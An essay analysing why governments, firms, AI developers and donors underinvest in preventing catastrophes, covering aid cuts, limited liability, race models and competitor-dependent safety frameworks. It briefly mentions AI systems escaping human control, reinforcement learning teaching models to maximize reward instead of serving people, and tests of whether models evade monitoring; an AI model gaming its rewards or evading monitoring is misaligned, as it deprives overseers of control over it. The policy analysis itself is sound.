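On 25 February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that defence spending would rise to 2.5% of GDP from April 2027. To pay for it, the government would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, saving about £6bn a year. Russia's war in Ukraine had lasted three years, and European governments had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them. Starmer said he was not happy to cut aid. Anneliese Dodds, the development minister, resigned three days later. She supported higher defence spending and accepted that some of the money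 might come from aid, but had expected ministers to discuss taxes and borrowing rules as well.

Britain could have afforded both. If θ is 2, taking another 0.2% of national income from consumers would make each remaining pound only about 0.4% more valuable. A programme that returned £1.60 for every pound would still return more than £1.59. The government cut aid because it had promised not to raise the main taxes and had limited its own borrowing, so it looked for the money in existing budgets. Most of the people who benefit from British aid live abroad and can't vote in British elections.

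Global health security, meaning work to detect and contain dangerous diseases before they spread between countries, depends partly on that budget. In June 2025 Britain pledged £1.25bn for 2026 to 2030 to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries and maintains emergency stockpiles for outbreaks. That is 24% less than the £1.65bn Britain promised for the previous five years. In November Britain pledged £850m, down from £1bn, to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and also pays for laboratories and disease surveillance.

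These cuts were smaller than the 40% reduction in aid as a share of national income, so ministers gave the two funds some protection. The Fleming Fund, which helped countries in Africa and Asia track drug-resistant infections, did worse. In 2023 the government promised the programme £210m over three years, but in July 2025 it said it would stop the funding. The annual saving was about 1% of the money moving to defence. Surveillance is easy to cut because when it works, outbreaks stay small and few voters hear about them.

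Meanwhile, the government was spending more on biosecurity at home. In June 2025 it announced £1bn for a national biosecurity centre at Weybridge, in southern England, which studies animal diseases. The October 2026 security package described earlier included another £165m for biosecurity. Ministers evidently still took biological threats seriously, but they favoured work inside Britain over work abroad. An outbreak that starts overseas can reach Britain, so some of the overseas work they gave up had also protected British people.

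There is a reasonable case for putting defence first. If the extra £6bn a year makes a major war less likely, it is safety work, and it also raises the value of preventing other things that might kill people later. Making that case requires estimating how much the money would reduce the chance of war and comparing that with what it would achieve in disease surveillance or other aid. The government published no such comparison with its decision. Even a convincing estimate would justify higher defence spending without showing that the money had to come from aid.

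Cuts made in an emergency can also outlast it. In 2021, Britain reduced its aid budget, which helps other countries detect pandemics, from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income. It cited the cost of Covid-19 and called the reduction temporary, but it never restored the money, so the cuts of 2025 started from that lower level.

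## When those who decide expect to escape the loss

The loss an actor bears (B in the rule for the next dollar) can shrink even if the danger and the actor's bank balance stay the same. For example, a company's assets may be worth far less than the damage it could do, or its owners may believe they have somewhere safe to go.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how a cap on losses affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because a court can't collect more than $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company that owns $100m and is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

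Now take a firm worth $10bn whose product has a 10% chance of causing $1tn of harm. On the curve used earlier it would spend nothing on prevention, so suppose that safety is much cheaper here and that every $347m halves the chance. In symbols, δ(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/0.5), where x is spending in billions of dollars. The firm keeps spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar:

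0.2·e^(−x/0.5)·10 = 1, so x = 0.5·ln 2 ≈ 0.35

Society would replace the 10 with 1,000, which gives $2.65bn. The same calculation for firms of other sizes gives:

| Most the firm can lose | What it spends on prevention | Chance of disaster that remains | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | Nothing | 10% | $100bn |
| $10bn | $0.35bn | 5% | $50bn |
| $100bn | $1.5bn | 0.5% | $5bn |
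| $1tn | $2.65bn | 0.05% | $0.5bn |

The $10bn firm saves $2.3bn on prevention and leaves everyone facing an expected loss of $50bn. It is also too willing to launch the product, because it will go ahead for any profit above $0.85bn, the sum of its prevention spending and its own expected loss.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. In this example, a firm with about $370bn to lose would spend the full $2.65bn to escape liability. The $10bn firm still wouldn't, because risking bankruptcy costs it only $0.85bn. It also wouldn't want full insurance, since 99% of the premium would cover harm it would never have to pay for. Some governments therefore make insurance compulsory.

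Companies respond to limits on what they can lose. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up pollution left by insolvent subsidiaries. Courts in some regions already took that view, so *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) could compare plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents already had it. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by 5–9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. Those plants also made 15–17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution. Output hardly changed, so the likely cause was less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's argument implies.

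In 2001 Texas did the opposite by requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they couldn't pay for. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially. Violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from the worst small drillers going out of business.

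### How much could an AI developer lose?

The largest AI developers now have a great deal to lose. Anthropic became a $1tn company when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. In the table above, its owners would have every reason to prevent a $1tn disaster. But losing the whole company would cost them only about 6% of what Covid-19 is estimated to have cost the United States.

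Victims could collect much less than shareholders would lose, because most of a young company's value is expected future profit. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's money on hand before the share sale at $131bn, against roughly $800bn of commitments to buy computing power. Insurance wouldn't fill the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The shortfall doesn't by itself make owners less careful, because their incentive depends on what they would lose, not on who would receive it.

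A developer's accident can also hurt its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to consider the damage its own accident would do to them.

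Some of the loss may fall instead on the businesses that buy an AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety and then negotiates its fees. The businesses add their own safety training and compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider isn't liable, but it can charge more for a safer model.

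Because the provider bargains over the fee, it keeps only part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses, so it may underinvest. A provider that keeps half would turn down an improvement that costs $6m and is worth $10m to its customers. In Tsoy's formulas, when the businesses are also investing, the provider invests a fraction s^(1/(1−ρ)) of the level that would maximise the industry's profit, where s is the share of the gain it keeps and ρ measures how well its safety data carry over to the businesses' own tasks. If both are one half, it invests about a quarter of that level. By contrast, competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

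Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The omission matters because the provider in Tsoy's model invests in safety only as much as its customers will pay for. A travel agency will pay to avoid a chatbot that embarrasses it, but it has little reason to pay extra for an AI model that is less likely to help someone build a biological weapon, because almost none of that harm would fall on the agency.

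### Gambling for resurrection

Shareholders of a firm close to bankruptcy have even less at stake than its assets suggest, because lenders have first claim on those assets. Suppose a developer has assets of $10bn and debts of $12bn. If it carries on carefully, the lenders take everything and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead skip months of testing and launch a product early, with a 20% chance of raising its assets to $20bn and an 80% chance of an accident that cuts them to $4bn.

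The launch loses money on average, lowering the firm's expected assets to $7.2bn. But the shareholders keep $8bn if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails, so the launch is worth $1.6bn to them. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. If the developer owed only $2bn, the same launch would cut the shareholders' expected stake from $8bn to $5.2bn, and they would refuse it.

Political leaders can face the same choice. A prime minister on course to lose the next election might suspend safety inspections so that a new plant can open before the vote. If the plant is popular, the prime minister may stay in office. If it explodes, they lose an office they would have lost anyway. Rulers who don't depend on the people they might harm have a different incentive.

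The evidence on firms is mixed. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Gambling could explain this, but so could the shortage of cash described earlier. They cite several studies in which distressed firms took bigger risks and several that found no such pattern. One likely reason for the mixed results is that managers, unlike shareholders with many investments, may lose their careers if the firm collapses.

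An AI developer could reach this position without any change in the technology. Anthropic's customers pay mostly for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. The company warned investors that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It was far from that point in 2026, with $131bn on hand.

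### Bailouts

Owners also have less to lose if they expect the government to rescue them. Suppose the owners of the $100bn firm in the table expect a 50% chance that a rescue will cover their whole loss. They then act as if they had $50bn at stake. They spend $1.15bn on prevention instead of $1.5bn, and the remaining chance of disaster doubles to 1%. Limited liability weakens incentives most at small firms, whereas governments are more likely to rescue large ones.

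A rescue can do damage even when it doesn't save the shareholders. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company and shareholders lost heavily, but many of AIG's trading partners got their money in full. Lenders who expect the same treatment have less reason to charge a reckless company higher interest.

For AI this is still speculation. The journalist Charlie Warzel, quoted in The Week, accuses industry leaders of warning that a slowdown would wreck the AI economy and drag America down with it. Officials who believed that might rescue a developer that had run out of money, but they would find it much harder to justify saving one whose product had just killed thousands of people.

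### Shelters and other private protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-protection", which lowers the chance of a loss, from "self-insurance", which lowers its size. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries. Stopping dangerous viruses from escaping laboratories makes a pandemic less likely for everyone. A remote house stocked with a year's food may reduce the harm to the people inside, but it does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

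If someone who has spent s on private protection still stands to lose L(s), the next dollar of prevention is worth −δ′(x)·L(s) to them. A better shelter lowers L, so its owner gains less from prevention. For a billionaire who values their life and fortune at $10bn, cutting the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10m, but only $2m if they have a shelter that would save four-fifths of that value.

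The billionaire can easily afford both a shelter and prevention. According to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026), one manufacturer's most expensive model costs about $40m, or 0.4% of the billionaire's fortune. At that price, the billionaire should buy one if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. But having a shelter gives them less selfish reason to pay for prevention.

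How much funding prevention loses depends on why people were paying for it. A donor who gives to protect strangers has the same reason to give after buying a bunker. Someone who supported higher taxes for pandemic monitoring only to protect their own family may stop. A bunker also replaces prevention only if it preserves most of what its owner values. Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods with an ordinary market value, not things that are unique or irreplaceable. A bunker can store food and medicine, but its owner would still lose most of their friends and the society that made their fortune worth having.

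Several reports describe technology executives preparing to escape a disaster. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AI as capable as people (Dupré, 2025, *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*). In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described owning guns, gold, gas masks and land in Big Sur. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance", according to Exame. Early staff at Anthropic discussed buying remote land as a refuge from an AI disaster, but *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (Vesti.az, 2026) reports no purchase.

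These stories illustrate the idea, but none shows that anyone spent less on prevention as a result. Anthropic is an awkward case for the theory, because all seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at about $37.8bn when the company was worth $380bn. The pledged money has yet to be given, and much of it may go to causes other than safety. Still, people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely both to buy shelters and to fund prevention. A good test would compare people's giving and political views before and after they bought a shelter.

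### A danger that nobody can escape

A bunker might protect its owner from riots, a long power cut or some pandemics. By definition it can't protect anyone from human extinction, so L stays the same however much the owner spends on it. Buying a bunker is therefore no reason to spend less on preventing extinction. But an owner who wrongly believes it has an 80% chance of saving them from extinction will value prevention only a fifth as much as before, even though they are in just as much danger.

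Decision-makers who can't escape a disaster still bear only a small part of the total loss. Suppose the 100 most powerful people at an AI company each value their own life at $1bn, or $100bn in total. At $7m each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300tn, so the decision-makers bear roughly 0.004% of the loss, even counting only Americans. The threat of a lawsuit can't make up the difference, because no court would be left to hear it, so any penalty would have to come before the disaster.

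People inside the leading AI companies often talk about extinction as a danger to everyone, themselves included. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling AI systems, puts the chance of extinction over the next decade above 10%, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 the leaders of rival developers agreed that it was time to slow down. Such statements are easy to make, but they would be odd coming from people who expected to escape the disaster. Anthropic gives a different reason for continuing, which is that everyone could end up less safe if slowing down let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson finds this reason unconvincing in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*.

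## When rivalry or war makes safety a handicap

A developer that delays a product for a month of testing has to pay the testers, and may also lose customers to a rival that launches first. In the rule for the next dollar, λ is what the safety money would be worth in its best other use. In a race, the full price of safety also includes a lower chance of winning:

price of safety = λ + q·G

Here q is the fall in the actor's chance of winning, and G is how much better it is to win than to lose. For the actor that would lose $200bn in a catastrophe, safety work that costs $1m is worth $2m. If the work also lowers its chance of winning a $50bn market by 1 in 10,000, it costs the actor another $5m on average. The total cost is then $6m, which is more than the work is worth. Without the rival, the work would have been worth funding, even if the actor had the same wealth and just as much to lose.

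War raises G, because losing can mean conquest. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in case a Soviet attack cut them off from Washington. He knew this made a launch by mistake more likely, but commanders who had to wait for an order might have lost their weapons before it came. War also diverts money to defence, but safety becomes a greater handicap even in a country with money to spare.

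### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so lowering s has a large effect on who wins.

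Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1, μ = 1) and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of success and there is no disaster. But either team can do better by accepting a 10% risk of disaster. Its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5%, so its chance of success is 0.595 × 0.9, or 53.6%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep reducing safety until the added risk of disaster cancels the benefit of being more likely to finish first.

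To find that point, suppose all n teams have safety level s and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(e·n)

With two teams, this gives s = 0.5. Each team has a 25% chance of success, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team gains by being careful alone, though both would be better off if both had stayed safe.

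Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, because a team that probably wouldn't have won has little to lose by taking risks. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

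More surprisingly, information can make teams less careful. A team that learns it is weak can compete only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of one bitter rival can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. At any higher level, the rival could overtake it by cutting its own precautions and still have some chance of success. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a level of 0.4, because losing bothers the rival less.

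The percentages mean little because the model assumes that there is one prize, that safety always slows a team down, and that nobody fines a careless team or refuses to buy its product. But AI developers in 2026 share a market, and some of their customers will pay for reliability. The model is more useful for showing why actors who all fear a disaster can still make one likely.

### When a safety advance makes a race more dangerous

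*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can also wait until they understand a technology better. In this model, research that makes a dangerous technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a country could field a powerful version of a new weapon with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker version with a 2% chance, and chooses the weaker one. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 10%, the country may switch to it, which would raise the risk the country creates from 2% to 10%.

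This is called risk compensation, and whether it outweighs the safety improvement depends on how large the improvement is. Cutting the powerful version's risk to 1% would make everyone safer even if the country switched. A smaller improvement also helps if the country was already using the powerful version. AI safety work could run into the same problem when a developer is holding back. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. Safeguards that persuaded OpenAI to restart the run but couldn't control the resulting model would make matters worse.

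In the earlier model, a smaller lead always means less safety when teams know each other's capabilities. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds instead that the effect depends on how hostile the countries are and how capable the one behind is. If hostility is moderate, or the country behind has little chance of winning, that country waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. A very hostile country that is not far behind may risk using technology it barely understands. Catching up makes it more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a design it understands better. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

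### Safeguards that depend on competitors

AI developers publish frameworks describing the safeguards they plan to have before they build or release more dangerous models. Some of these plans now depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

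The clause makes most sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strict rules at OpenAI achieve little once an equally capable model is available without them. It makes less sense for accidents, because each unsafe system adds another chance of disaster. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of escaping human control and OpenAI's has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one escapes is 10.9%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its own risk was 10%, that chance would rise to 19%. OpenAI's conditions should prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. By August 2026 it was preparing another version of its framework.

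In February 2025, Google DeepMind also warned in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do society much less good if only one company has them.

Anthropic changed its position more sharply. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company was giving up hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself.

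In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic argues that if careful developers slow down while others don't, everyone could end up less safe, partly because the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with similarly capable models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

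A promise like this can encourage rivals to be careful, because they know Anthropic will match them. But one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise. If the race is also close, neither promise applies, even though that is when developers have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it isn't obliged to.

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both slowed down without waiting for everyone else. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), but Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models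 to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in general releases. These decisions count against the idea that no company in a race can be careful alone. They don't show how long a company would hold back if a rival were overtaking it. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards.

### The end of Nunn-Lugar

Rivalry can also lead two governments to abandon joint safety work, even if both still fear the danger. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries whose governments had little money to guard them. The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400m to help secure and destroy the weapons. In most later years the programme cost $300m–500m, or around 0.1% of American military spending.

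The money helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. By 2012 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. It also helped Russia build a plant to destroy chemical weapons, while related American programmes paid for fences, cameras and alarms around stores of uranium and plutonium. The United States paid for a former enemy's security because thieves could have used a stolen warhead against Americans.

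In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement behind the programme when it expired in June 2013. Russia was much richer than in the 1990s and no longer wanted to receive aid, and some officials worried about giving Americans access to sensitive sites. A narrower agreement replaced the old one. American help with dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons in Russia ended, but joint work on securing nuclear material continued.

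That work mostly ended after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Congress moved to restrict the money, and in December Russian officials told American officials that they would refuse most further help from the start of 2015. The two countries stopped working together to protect Russian stores of weapons-usable material and to install radiation detectors at ports and border crossings. They still planned to cooperate on returning Soviet-supplied uranium from other countries to Russia.

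Continuing the work had become politically harder, although both countries could still pay for it and stolen uranium was as dangerous as before. American politicians would have had to send money to a country that had just seized part of its neighbour, and Russian officials would have had to let a hostile country's experts into nuclear sites. The damage may have been limited, because the two countries had already finished many of the most important improvements and Russia could afford to maintain them. But once the visits ended, Americans had much less chance to check whether Russia was maintaining them.

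### When shared danger brings rivals together

Rivals sometimes respond to a shared danger by cooperating. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link between their leaders and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. Leaving these out made the treaty easier to enforce, because each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory.

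The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet leaders had as much reason as anyone to fear an epidemic, but they could cheat with little risk of discovery.

Leading AI developers now say they want agreed limits of their own. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they could understand and monitor their models better. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve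 human control* reports that one aim is to stop careful developers from falling behind.

They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores on a logarithmic scale that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. He argues that new abilities tend to appear as this score improves, even when nobody can predict which ones. Mint's *Explained* reports that he also acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step.

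Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared such scores with an index of what finished models can do:

| OpenAI model | Prediction score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
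| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without changing how well the original model predicts text. Kaplan warned that a limit on prediction scores alone would push developers towards more of this training, and that badly designed rewards can teach models to maximize their reward instead of doing what people want. He preferred several measures together, including direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to help build its successor.

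Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Altman and Brockman hadn't proposed that. Enforcement is the harder problem. InfoCom notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say how to enforce the limits or what role governments would have, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores.

The two-team model gives a rough idea of how much checking such an agreement needs. If two bitter rivals promise complete safety and one secretly cuts corners, it can raise its chance of success from 50% to at most about 54%. If the other discovers this in time and the race resumes, the cheat's chance falls to 25%. Cheating therefore lowers a team's overall chance of success if the chance of discovery is above about 15%. With five rivals, a cheat can raise its chance of success from 20% to 36%, and a resumed race would leave it with only 4%. The chance of discovery then has to be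 at least about 50% to remove the advantage of cheating.

Inspections could therefore work without being perfect, but they become more important as more developers join the race. They also have to catch cheaters before they win, because a company or country with a decisive advantage might be able to ignore any punishment. Merging all the teams would remove the race in this model, but it would not settle whether a single dominant developer would be any safer.

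Developers may also be reluctant to share the information inspectors need. Publishing scores shows rivals how close they are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this knowledge can lead them to cut corners on safety. An independent auditor could avoid much of this problem by seeing the exact figures and announcing only whether a developer had crossed a limit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, is not legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. No Chinese developer signed it, so the American companies could all keep their promises and still worry that a Chinese competitor would overtake them.

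Rewards for staying in an agreement could help where violations are difficult to punish. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps its promise because breaking it would mean losing the benefits. When the prize for winning is large, however, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. A country that is almost level may prefer to compete, while one that is far behind has little to offer because it was no threat to the leader.

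## When a few donors pay for most of the work

Charitable donors have no rivals to beat, but even sincere donors can stop paying for reasons unrelated to the danger. A donor's business may fail, or a foundation's new president may prefer other causes. Losing one donor has little effect on a field with hundreds, but it can close much of a field if that donor paid for most of the work.

### Counting funders by size

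A field with four funders may depend almost entirely on one of them. The effective number of funders takes their sizes into account:

N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one funder's share of the total. Four equal funders give N = 4. If the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so N is 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. This field will lose 10% of its money on average, and so will a field with ten equal funders. But this field has a 1-in-10 chance of losing more than half its money, because that happens whenever its largest funder leaves. For the field with ten equal funders, the chance is only about 1 in 7,000. The difference matters because a research group that loses half its money lays people off, and many of them won't be available when funding recovers.

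Having more funders helps much less if they tend to leave together. If ρ is the correlation between one funder's leaving and another's, the field's total funding is as unpredictable as if it had this many equal, independent funders:

1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ten equal funders and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. Even a thousand equal funders would give only 2.

Concentrated funding also has an advantage. A donor who pays for 60% of a field knows that nobody else is likely to replace the money, and so has less reason to leave the cost to others.

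### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on pandemics, AI and other threats to humanity's future. By September it had committed about $160m. It quickly became one of the largest funders of AI safety. By rough estimates, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the field $73m in 2022, the Future Fund $32m up to August, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7m and the Long-Term Future Fund $5m. That makes the effective number of funders about 2.1, or 1.3 without the Future Fund.

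FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after its customers tried to withdraw money that it no longer had. The Future Fund's team resigned that week. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

Grantees who had already received their money were also at risk, because a bankruptcy court can recover some recent payments. Awesome Capital's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes university researchers who never received promised funds and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $27m and later decided to spin off its projects and close. According to Fortune (2022), the news organisation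 ProPublica had received only a third of a $5m grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism.

Some grantees found replacement funding. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, decided to give back $1.25m, and Open Philanthropy granted it the same amount that November. Open Philanthropy invited other grantees who had lost funding to apply, but warned that it was raising its standards and might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. It also spent $753,162 on career transitions for individuals who had lost their grants.

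Open Philanthropy was in a weak position to rescue anyone because most of its money came from a Facebook fortune, and shares in Facebook's parent company lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Donors who had made their money in technology and cryptocurrency also became poorer that year.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation still had billions of dollars when it decided to stop funding nuclear security. It had been giving about $15m a year, which in some years was close to half of the world's philanthropic funding for the field. Its main programme aimed to reduce the stocks of uranium and plutonium that could be used in bombs. An outside evaluation found no realistic path to the programme's largest goals, and in 2021 the foundation announced that it would stop after a last round of grants, which were worth about $30m and continued until 2023.

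In terms of the rule for the next dollar, MacArthur could still pay as much as before, but it expected each dollar to achieve less. That may have been a fair judgement of its own programme, but it was a poor guide to the danger, because Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons. MacArthur still left, and estimates from the time suggest that this cut philanthropic funding for nuclear security from about $47m a year to $32m.

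MacArthur's grantees had about two years to prepare, compared with a few days for the Future Fund's, and some replaced part of the money. The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes estimates of every country's nuclear arsenal, had relied partly on MacArthur and later received support from Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Longview had started a nuclear programme in 2022 partly because the field was short of funders. But newer donors did not quickly replace the whole $15m, so the field had to shrink.

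### The new AI fortunes

AI safety is much better funded than nuclear security, but its funding is also concentrated. If Coefficient Giving provides $1bn of the $1.85bn that Manifund expects for 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation provides $0.25bn, the effective number of funders can't be much above 3. The number is often lower for a single organisation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26.1m from Coefficient in 2026 and $0.65m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That gives Epoch an effective number of 1.05 among its large donors, although it also earns money from contracts.

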